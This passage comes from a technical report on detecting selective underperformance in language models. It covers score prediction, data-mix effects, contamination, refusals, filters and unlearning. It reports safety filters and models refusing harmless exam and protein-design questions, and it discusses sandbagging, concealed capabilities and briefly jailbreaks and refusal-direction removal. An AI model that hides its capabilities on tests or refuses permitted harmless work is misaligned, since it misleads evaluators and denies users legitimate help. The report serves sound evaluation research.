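Smola also split several collections by date, estimated the correlations from the older models, and used them to predict the newer models' scores. As a control, Smola did the same with random splits of the same sizes.

| Collection | Older models | Newer models | R-squared, newer models | R-squared, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
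| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version, split at January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data, split at January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Newer models appear about as easy to predict as randomly chosen ones, or even easier. This is partly misleading, because R-squared here compares a method's errors with those from always guessing the older models' average. If every newer model is much stronger, a method gets most of its R-squared just by predicting that they will all score higher.

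Suppose the newer models average 30 points more than the older ones and have an SD of only 5 points among themselves. If predictions for the newer models typically miss by 8 points, R-squared is 0.93 when measured against the older models' average but −1.56 when measured against the newer models' own average. The first figure is high because the predictions reflect the newer models' higher overall scores, even though they are too inaccurate to distinguish those models from one another.

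Smola made this correction. On HELM Lite, the corrected R-squared was 0.37, about 0.31 lower than for random splits. For the Epoch AI data split at January 2025, it was −0.96, so the typical miss was 1.4 times the newer models' SD. No other way of choosing the five predictors gave a corrected R-squared above zero. An auditor who knew the newer models' average would have done better to guess that than to use those correlations.

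The Open LLM Leaderboard was probably an easier case, because it dates models by when they were submitted, and a late submission can be a fine-tune of an old base model.

Sampling error explains only part of the difficulty with stronger models. With one predictor, the SD for a new prediction is the residual SD multiplied by

√(1 + 1/n + d²/(n − 1))

where n is the number of reference models and d is the new model's distance from their average on the predictor, in SDs. For a model 3 SDs above average, this factor is 1.16 with 30 unrelated reference models and 1.02 with 300.

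The greater risk is that the straight line may not continue beyond the reference models, as the formula assumes. Suppose virology scores rise by 0.8 points for each point in biology among the reference models, but by only 0.6 among stronger ones. For a model whose biology score is 30 points above the reference range, the expected virology score would be 6 points too high. Honest models at that level would seem to underperform, and adding more weak models to the reference set would not help.

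### Is the general factor weakening?

If models are becoming more specialised, general ability will predict their scores less well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests for this on four benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test. The table shows the share of variance in scores that the first principal component explains among models released in each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
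|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The paper links the fall to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It acknowledges that the evidence is limited. With only four models, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. One unusual model can also change that share a lot.

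The first component's share barely fell when the paper instead added models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones. It stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Part of this stability comes from the spread of release dates, which pushes correlations up. In a larger set of five benchmarks and 19 models, removing the trend with release date lowered the share from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, so general ability reflects more than release date.

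Correlations can also fall without the predictions getting worse in points. Suppose models' scores have an SD of 15 points and the prediction errors have an SD of 4.2, which gives an R-squared of 0.92. If a newer group of models has scores with an SD of only 6 points, the same errors give an R-squared of 0.5. An auditor can still use the old cutoff in points. The residuals of recent honest models are therefore more useful to track than the strength of the general factor.

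Relationships between particular subjects may be less stable. The paper calculated partial correlations within each period, controlling for general ability. The partial correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science questions fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Other pairs hardly changed. For example, the partial correlation between school word problems and graduate science went from −0.74 to −0.77. Each period had at most eight models, so chance could explain much of the fall. But an auditor who chose neighbouring subjects using 2023 models should check that those subjects still improve predictions for recent models.

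### Patterns specific to a family

Some model families have strengths that general ability does not capture. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Greg Burnham's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*. The essay used principal components to split scores into general capability and a remainder specific to the developer. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

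The second dimension of BenchPress's table shows a similar pattern. Four of the five models furthest towards its coding and long-document end are Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, and the fifth is Llama 4 Maverick. All five came out within about 14 months of each other, so we can't tell from this list how much of the pattern is due to the developer and how much to the period.

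Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, build family differences into the prediction. They assume that a few hidden skills, such as mathematics and reasoning, produce the scores. With a single skill, their model is

skill = family effect + effect of size and training data

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(weight × skill + easiness))

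The weight is how strongly a benchmark depends on the skill, and c is the score expected from guessing. All the models in a family share the family effect. When there are several skills, a family has a separate effect for each, so it can be strong in mathematics and weak in reasoning.

For example, two models might take a four-option test with a weight of 1 and an easiness of 0. If size and training data together contribute 1 to each model's skill, and the models' family effects are +0.5 and −0.5, their expected scores are 86% and 72%. Someone predicting from size alone would miss this gap of about 15 points.

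An auditor is in a better position, because the audited model's other scores already reflect its family's skills. A model from a family that is weak in biology will usually score low on several biology subjects, which lowers its expected virology score too. But if the target subject depends on a skill that the other subjects barely measure, a family-wide weakness in that skill will appear in the residual and look like selective underperformance.

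Cai and colleagues fitted the framework to 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They conclude that patterns varying by skill and family describe the scores better than a single relationship between size and performance. They also prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few models. The proof does not cover adding more models to a fixed number of families. For example, testing more Llama fine-tunes would help us learn about Llama, but we would learn very little about how the next family might differ.

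### Auditing a new frontier family

For academic subjects like those in MMLU, an auditor can reasonably start by assuming that the correlations will hold for a new model family, with prediction errors somewhat larger than the usual test suggests (about 12% larger in Smola's MMLU results). The auditor should not assume this for agentic or highly specialised tests, or for a model that outscores every reference model on the predictor subjects.

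The mix of families in the reference set affects the cutoff as well as the prediction. Suppose an honest model's residual on a subject is the sum of a shift shared by its whole family, with an SD of 3 points, and an independent shift specific to that model, with an SD of 4 points. If the reference models come from many families, their residual SD is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which is also the correct SD for a model from a new family.

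If the models used to fit the line all come from one family, the line absorbs that family's shift and the residual SD appears to be 4 points. But a new family has its own shift. Combining both families' shifts with the residual gives a true SD around the line of √(3² + 3² + 4²) = 5.8 points for models in the new family. The cutoff of 3.13 SDs for 57 subjects would be set at 12.5 points, only about 2.1 true SDs, so an honest model would average 0.9 false flags instead of 0.05.

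The auditor can guard against this by leaving out each reference family in turn, predicting its scores from the other families, and calculating the residual SD from the prediction errors. Each family should count equally so that the one with the most fine-tunes doesn't dominate. With only eight families, the estimated size of the shared shift will typically be off by about a quarter, which is a reason to set the cutoff a little higher. Several of the families should be recent and about as strong as the audited model.

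If the developer has released other models in the family, the auditor can compare the model's residual with theirs. Subtracting a sibling's residual removes the shift the models share but adds the sibling's own variation. In the example, subtracting one sibling's residual raises the SD from 5 points to 5.7, while subtracting the average of three siblings' residuals lowers it to 4.6. The comparison can only reveal underperformance that the siblings do not share. If all the models fall short by the same amount, the family may be weak in the subject, or the developer may have suppressed every model's score.

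## Which gaps come from uneven training data?

An honest model can score far below expectations if its developer chose different training data from the developers of the reference models. A gap appears when the model's training data covers the target subject less than the other models' data does, or covers related subjects more. If little text on a subject exists anywhere, every model does badly on it, so the expected score is low too.

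### Rare facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) measured how unevenly models learn facts. Some questions named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 44% for researchers in programming languages and 18% for those in computer architecture, even though the architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average. Li suspects that tutorials, blog posts and course materials explain the difference, but did not measure them.

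The language of the training text probably matters too. For 78 questions about places and institutions, views of the English Wikipedia page predicted whether models knew the answer, and adding the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the topic did not improve the prediction. A model trained on unusually little English, or on an unusually large amount of another language, could therefore know different facts from the reference models.

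Recall of rare facts also depends heavily on a model's size. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of Li's questions answered correctly by about 16 points, and newer models did not reliably answer more of them correctly than older ones of the same size. Reasoning improved much faster, with scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, rising by about 2 points a month.

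A recent small model may therefore reason as well as an older model ten times its size but score about 16 points lower on recall of these facts. If an auditor predicts scores on a fact-heavy subject from scores on reasoning-heavy ones, using a reference set of mostly older models, the small model's score will look suspiciously low. The auditor can reduce this error by adding recent models of similar size to the reference set and a test of general factual recall to the predictors.

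### Synthetic textbooks

Some developers use language models to write much of their training text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, Microsoft trained a model of similar size without ordinary web pages. The table shows how its scores differed from those of phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web and synthetic text.

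| Training text | MMLU | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

This evidence is unusually direct because the experimenters changed the data themselves. An auditor who predicted the TriviaQA score from the other three tests would find a gap of at least 15 points, but would see no sign of the problem in the MMLU score.

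Microsoft responded by putting more web text into the final mix. After its main training, phi-4 trailed phi-3-medium on TriviaQA by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. The finished model still did badly on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, as the next table shows. Data may not be the only reason, because phi-4's later training included examples meant to reduce made-up answers, and it may have declined some questions that phi-3 guessed at.

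| Model | Parameters | MMLU | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3 | 14 billion | 77.9 | 44.6 | 7.6 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.8 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 85.3 | 80.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 86.3 | 66.3 | 20.9 |

### Strong mathematics, weak recall

Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 are about the same size and have almost the same MMLU score. Qwen scores 14 points higher on MATH but only half as high as Llama on SimpleQA. Meta reports a MATH score of 77 for Llama, so part of Qwen's lead there comes from strict formatting rules that Llama often broke.

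The two families show a similar pattern on Li's questions. Several small Qwen models recalled only as much as typical models 30 to 40% of their size, while two Llama models with 70 billion parameters recalled as much as models about four times their size. By Li's trend line, the Qwen models are 6 to 8 points below expectation and the Llama models are 9 to 10 points above. Heavy training on mathematics and code would produce Qwen's profile, but the scores alone can't establish the cause.

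A newer Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scores lower in law than expected, but not by enough to count as an anomaly. *Encyclo-K* (2025), which builds its questions from statements of knowledge, reports scores in 11 subjects. The model averages 51.8% but gets 43.4% in law, lower than nine other reasoning models, four of which have lower averages than it does. A straight line fitted to those nine models gives an expected law score of 53.8%. The gap is about 10 points, or 2.7 SDs after allowing for the uncertainty of a line based on nine models. With so few models and 11 subjects to check, the cutoff would be about 3.6 SDs.

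### Practice with one test format

A model can lose points in a subject it is good at because its training included little practice with the test's format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics questions, and both leads shrank to half a point.

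They also asked the same questions in a cloze format. In a cloze test, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the list of options. The table shows the newer models' lead in each format.

| Benchmark | Lead in cloze format | Lead in multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
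| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

The newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily know more. All 57 MMLU subjects share this format, so poor preparation for it lowers every score and barely changes the residuals. Residuals can mislead when the target subject and its related subjects are tested in different formats. For example, an auditor who predicted a multiple-choice virology score from cloze scores in biology could mistake a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions for a gap in virology knowledge.

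Specialised tests can have the same problem. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied a test in which models diagnose patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. Base models scored poorly at first but about as well as doctors after practising the task.

### When the neighbours are too high

A target score can also look low because the scores used to predict it are inflated. One cause is contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this by showing models only part of each problem in MATH-500, a popular selection of competition problems. Qwen2.5 models still got many of the answers right, and they showed strong signs of contamination on two other mathematics tests, AMC and AIME 2024. They also did well on newer problems, so their mathematical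 ability was real, but the older tests probably overstated it.

The earlier virology example can show what this does to an audit. Suppose a model is exactly average in every subject, so its virology score is 60%, as expected. Leaked questions then raise its biology score by 1.5 SDs. Biology has a weight of 0.674 in the prediction and virology scores have an SD of 12 points, so the expected virology score becomes

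60 + 0.674 × 1.5 × 12 = 72%

The model now appears to score 12 points, or 2.4 residual SDs, below its predicted score. If the auditor named virology in advance, that gap is large enough to flag even with the risk of a false flag limited to 1%.

The general baseline leaves biology out, so it still gives an expected virology score of 60%. The auditor can also predict biology from the rest of the battery, and would find the actual biology score 3.2 residual SDs too high. Neither check helps if leaks have raised the whole battery by the same 1.5 SDs. The expected virology score is then 77% with the neighbour baseline and 75% with the general one.

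New questions are a better check for leaked questions. Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected its training data. It beat several much larger models, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation for its high MATH score. If a model's biology score drops on new questions of equal difficulty while other models' scores hold steady, the auditor should recalculate the expected virology score from the new biology score.

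### Giving every model the same practice

If unequal preparation causes many gaps, giving every model the same preparation should shrink them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions, and then gave it that benchmark's test.

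Kendall's tau measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. It is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, was the largest outlier, and its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

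The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, so the share outside it fell from 30% to 14%. This suggests that about half of the variation not explained by general ability came from unequal preparation. Among the Qwen models alone, the share outside the first component fell from 26% to 7%.

An auditor should not assume that half of the residual variance on an MMLU subject is due to preparation. The 24 benchmarks differ in format far more than MMLU's subjects do, so practice had more differences to even out. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Fine-tuning can also teach missing facts as well as familiarity with the task. And because it can bring out knowledge that a model is withholding, a gap that closes after practice may have come from either uneven training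 or withholding.

If the variance outside general ability fell this much on the subjects in an audit, a residual SD of 5.0 points would shrink to about 3.4, and the auditor could detect smaller drops. But the auditor would have to fine-tune every reference model as well as the audited one, and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

The choice of training examples can also affect a model's score. When Wang and Heckel trained one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples, its MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points depending on the source of the examples. They propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model trains on that example, then on the test's own questions, where it earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its attempts. With this method, the choice of example changed the score by less than 1 point.

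Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a Qwen base model for mathematics with versions that developers had trained further. Those versions led by 27 points on average in published results, but the lead almost vanished once all the models had practised. Versions trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Leaked questions may have helped the base model catch up on MATH-500, although they also saw the gains from further training shrink in Llama models.

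### Do related models share the gap?

If thin data caused a gap, other models trained on the same data should have it too. Version names don't reliably identify those models. Li compared models' wrong answers about rare facts, since two unrelated models seldom invent the same wrong answer. Models that appeared to share weights gave the same wrong answer to 30% to 55% of the questions that both got wrong. The median for models from different companies was zero.

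By this measure, each version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 appears to come from a separate training run, though each comparison used only 11 to 48 questions. Models that one company trains separately may still share training data.

A gap shared by related models is only moderate evidence of an innocent cause, because the company may have suppressed the subject in every model. Suppose related models share the gap in 80% of cases caused by uneven data and 40% of cases caused by concealment. An auditor who had put the chance of concealment at 10% would lower it to about 5% after finding a shared gap.

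If the base model has the same gap, later training did not create it, which rules out a password lock or unlearning added to the finished model. The developer could still have removed the material before training began. The auditor should compare the base model with other base models and test it in a format it can handle. Pythia base models did no better than chance on MMLU before practice, so their scores could not show a gap.

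If the base model lacks the gap, later training caused it, but the developers may not have intended it. Li cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that models can lose facts during successive rounds of fine-tuning.

### Are the errors on rare facts?

A model with little training text on a subject should do nearly as well as comparable models on well-known facts but much worse on obscure ones. An auditor can check for this pattern by sorting the questions by how many comparable models answer them correctly. A model told to fail the whole subject would probably miss easy questions too. But a model or developer that hid only specialist knowledge could produce the same pattern as too little training text.

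A model may also miss a rare fact that it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 store 95% to 98% of the facts it tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% when they answer directly. With reasoning, they fail to recall 11% or 12%. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) similarly found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, and that weaker models such as Qwen3-32B benefit most.

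A rise in the target score when an auditor turns on reasoning therefore does not show that the model was withholding knowledge. The ordinary effect of reasoning varies widely, from −11 to +17 points in Li's 30 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.3. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts with more than one documented answer. Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol but did not help every model. The auditor should compare the rise on the target with the same model's rise on neighbouring subjects that depend as much on rare facts.

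### Does the training data predict the gap?

Phi-4's developer published the mix of data used to train the model: 40% synthetic text, 20% code, 15% ordinary web pages, 15% rewritten web pages, and 10% other sources, such as academic papers and books. An auditor who read these figures before seeing any scores could have predicted strong reasoning and weak factual recall.

The prediction is weak evidence unless it is specific. Phi-4's training mix would explain low scores on many fact-heavy subjects at once, but not a low score in virology alongside normal scores in anatomy and microbiology, unless the description of the mix included something specific to virology.

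Most developers publish much less than this, and an auditor usually has to take the description on trust. A developer that wanted to hide a capability could describe its data so as to make the gap look natural. An auditor with access to the data and enough computing power could train smaller models on the described mix and see whether they have the gap. When Abdin and colleagues compared data mixes, the ranking was much the same for models with 7 billion parameters as for models with 14 billion, provided the mixes were different enough.

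## Can refusals look like missing knowledge?

A refusal looks like missing knowledge when the scoring software counts it as a wrong answer, and the effect can be large. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores that the evaluator Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Fable scored 93.2% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safety filters had blocked, and 55.6% when those questions counted as failures. The same change lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. An auditor who saw only the lower scores would find what looks like selective underperformance, a strong model with a gap of nearly 40 points in science.

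### How refusals change a score

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. Many also run separate filters that block a request before the model sees it, or cut off a reply partway through. Both measures mostly affect biology, chemistry and security, and can also stop the model from answering harmless exam questions.

Suppose a model refuses 30 of the 100 questions on a chemistry test and gets 80% of the other 70 right. That makes 56 right answers, so a script that counts refusals as errors reports 56%. If the model would have got every refused question right, its true score is 86%. In general, if a model gets c of n questions right and refuses r, its true score is between c/n and (c + r)/n. The low end is unlikely on a four-option test, because guessing on the 30 refused questions would bring the score to about 63%.

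The model's 80% accuracy on the questions it answered is a fair estimate of its true score only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. If the refused questions cover specialised material and the model would have got half of them right, its true score is 71%. If they are easy questions that happen to contain alarming words, and the model would have got 95% right, its true score is about 85%.

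The two groups can differ a lot. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on a test called SRE Bench. The score was 22.9% with their help and 10.7% when those tasks counted as failures. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and, with help, 32 of the other 195 (16%). The flagged tasks were probably harder, though the weaker fallback models may explain part of the difference. Either way, 42% probably overstates how well Fable 5.1 would have done on the whole test.

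### How often models refuse science questions

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, which differed mainly in the target protein: (1) a harmless human protein, (2) a protein from a dangerous germ, or (3) a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Each of 19 models received every version five times. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

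| Model | Human protein | Dangerous germ | Toxin or controlled organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Refusals on the harmless version more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. If a test counted these refusals as errors, the newer model would seem to have lost much of the older one's knowledge of protein design.

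Filters account for many of these refusals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 routine analyses adapted from published biology research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, while the model itself declined only 4%. The model might also have declined some of the blocked requests if they had reached it.

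The refusal rate also depends on the harness. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1 refused 49% of the tasks on one biology benchmark with a harness called Pi, but 17% with Anthropic's Claude Code. On another benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Fable 5.1 refused nearly all tasks on pathogens but none on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice.

Filters also block ordinary exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by a pseudonymous author, sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

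| MMLU subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

If blocks counted as wrong answers, Fable would score 0% in high school biology, far below the 25% expected from guessing. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, so the questions did not cause software errors. With 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the difference between biology and virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics.

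An average refusal rate can hide this concentration. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent evaluator, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across its ten tests, mostly on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's two scores imply that Opus answered between 38% and 44% of the questions. Its right answers added 38 percentage points to the score, and Fable got 56% of the questions right by itself, which leaves at most 44% for Opus.

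These rates can change even if the model doesn't, because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. It can also change the fallback model. In Vals AI's tests of Fable 5, flagged questions went to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5. An auditor should record the test date and the harness, and avoid comparing scores from before and after such a change.

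### Do refusals hide knowledge or ignorance?

A model may decline a question that it could not have answered anyway. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,000 dangerous requests from six scientific fields. To check for this problem, they ran a pilot study of five models, taking the requests that had drawn harmless replies and asking each model whether it had enough knowledge to answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. The models usually answered yes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most harmless replies came from the models' safety training (alignment) and only a few from missing knowledge.

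The pilot relies on the models' self-reports, and a model may overestimate what it knows. It also takes much less knowledge to understand what a chemical is than to make a weapon with it.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) directly tested what Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B knew by giving them the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, first in the usual multiple-choice form and then without the answer options. Llama refused in about 10% of its attempts at the open-ended version and Qwen in about 1%, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice version. They chose the right option about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

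So these refusals were not a sign of ignorance, at least in two small models. But recognising the right option is easier than producing an answer, so the models might have got some of the refused questions wrong in open-ended form.

The instruction to reply with a single letter seems to prevent the refusal. Nearly all of Llama's refusals start with "I". On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer, adding this instruction cut the probability of a reply starting with "I" from about 50% to 5%. Refusal training may therefore have little effect on multiple-choice scores collected this way, but filters outside the model can still lower them. The MMLU test of Fable 5 also asked for only a letter, and the filter still blocked 43 of the 120 questions.

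### Gaps across a whole cluster

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 with complete results. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated with results on OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77.

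Three factors explained 77% of the variance, against 47% for a single factor:

- **Refusal strictness** combines the tests of harmful requests with OR-Bench-Hard, which counts in the opposite direction.
- **Truthfulness** is almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm** rests on a general test of harmful requests and a health test, and correlates with strictness at 0.65.

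One statistical check favoured two factors instead of three, so the number of factors is uncertain. The trade-off between the two kinds of request appears in the correlations themselves, so it does not depend on how many factors there are.

Wintermute and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology. Across 16 combinations, refusal rates on routine tasks correlated at 0.91 with refusal rates on tasks that concealed a real hazard. The combinations involved only ten models from four companies, so the correlation is based on few independent cases.

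If refusals count as errors, a model that often refuses hazardous questions should score low in several hazardous subjects. Refusals explain low scores in virology, biology and chemistry together better than they explain a low score in virology alone. The general baseline is a better comparison for such a model than the neighbour baseline, because refusals in biology also lower the virology score that the neighbour baseline predicts.

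Refusals can lower scores more in one hazardous subject than in another. Fable 5's filter blocked biology questions but none on computer security. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 11% of the biology requests and 42% of the pharmacology requests that Jiang and colleagues tested, so its safety training also seems to work unevenly across subjects. A low score in only one hazardous subject could therefore still come from a filter that covers only that subject.

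### Vague and partial answers

A model can also hold back without openly refusing. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, 15.8% of replies attempted the task but left out substantial parts and added explicit caveats. They also have a category for replies in which a model says it cannot do a task, rather than that it should not. A reader could easily take such a reply as an admission of ignorance.

Refusal tests often miss deliberately vague answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer safe ones. BioTIER counts blocked and empty replies as refusals, but it counts a reply that addresses the substance of the request as an answer, even if the reply is incomplete or wrong. A refusal test may therefore record a deliberately vague answer as cooperation while a knowledge test records it as an error, and neither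 result would show that the model was holding back.

Matched tasks can help distinguish refusals from missing knowledge. If a model says it cannot design a molecule that binds to a toxin, but readily designs one for a human protein, it probably doesn't lack the general skill. Caveats alone are weaker evidence that a model is withholding knowledge. Across the 19 models, just over a fifth of non-refusal replies were partial or evasive, and that share was about the same for human proteins as for toxins and controlled organisms.

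### Separating refusals from errors

The simplest remedy is to count right answers, wrong answers, refusals and blocked requests separately, and to report the range of possible scores as well as the score itself. Wintermute and colleagues identified filter blocks by each company's standard message or code, and had another model check the remaining transcripts for refusals. The replies alone may not show which model answered. When Claude Code switched from Fable to Opus, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find it.

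On multiple-choice tests, an auditor can take whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have started its reply with a refusal. This requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The method also cannot get past an outside filter or stop a model from deliberately favouring a wrong letter.

A more direct remedy is to test a version without refusal training or filters, such as Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos. If the gap disappears on the same questions, refusals probably caused it. If the gap remains, it has another cause, perhaps too little training data or deliberate removal of the knowledge. Such a version can still hold back in other ways, as Mythos's reasoning about DNA screening suggested.

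An auditor who has a model's weights can make a version that refuses less often. Epifantsev and colleagues compared Llama's internal activity on requests it refused with its activity on requests it answered, and used the average difference as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from Llama's activity made it less likely to refuse open-ended WMDP questions, but barely changed the probability it gave to the right letter in multiple-choice questions. The procedure therefore seems to reduce refusals without damaging the knowledge that the test measures.

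### What an outsider can conclude

An auditor can check whether refusals are enough to explain a gap even without an unrestricted version of the model. Suppose the expected score is 80%, the residual SD is 5 points and the cutoff for 57 subjects is 3.13 SDs, or about 16 points. The model in the first example has a possible range of 56% to 86%, which includes the expected score, so refusals could explain the entire gap.

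Suppose another model refuses 10 of the 100 questions and gets 50 right. Even if it had answered all 10 correctly, it would have scored 60%, which is still 20 points below the expected score. Refusals cannot explain the remaining gap, so the score stays flagged as too low.

The auditor can get a more precise answer by comparing models only on the questions the audited model answered. In the first example, that means rescoring the reference models on the same 70 questions and repeating the regression. This corrects for the difficulty of the refused questions, but it shortens the test. If the audited model does as well as expected, it has no unusual weakness on those 70 questions. It might still know less than other models about the 30 questions it refused.

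Scores from the same developer's other models can help show whether a gap comes from refusals or missing knowledge, but the models' filters may differ. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Fable 5 sends biology questions to a fallback model, but Claude Opus 5 does not, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. A biology gap that appears in Fable 5 but not in Opus 5 could therefore come entirely from the filter.

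When the score will help decide which safeguards a model needs, an evaluator should plan for the top of the range (86% in the first example), because a refusal may not keep knowledge from a determined user. When Jiang and colleagues tried three simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) on Llama 4 Maverick, the share of harmful replies rose from 28% to between 80% and 88%.

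## What do unlearning and data filtering do to neighbouring subjects?

Unlearning can badly damage a model's knowledge of the subjects closest to the one a developer wants to remove. When Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, the model's score on MMLU's virology questions fell to about chance, while its college biology score barely changed. Data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training text, seems to have little effect on unrelated subjects, but there is less evidence about its effect on the closest ones.

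### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) comes from the 2024 paper that introduced WMDP, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used unlearning methods. When a model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations for dangerous text:

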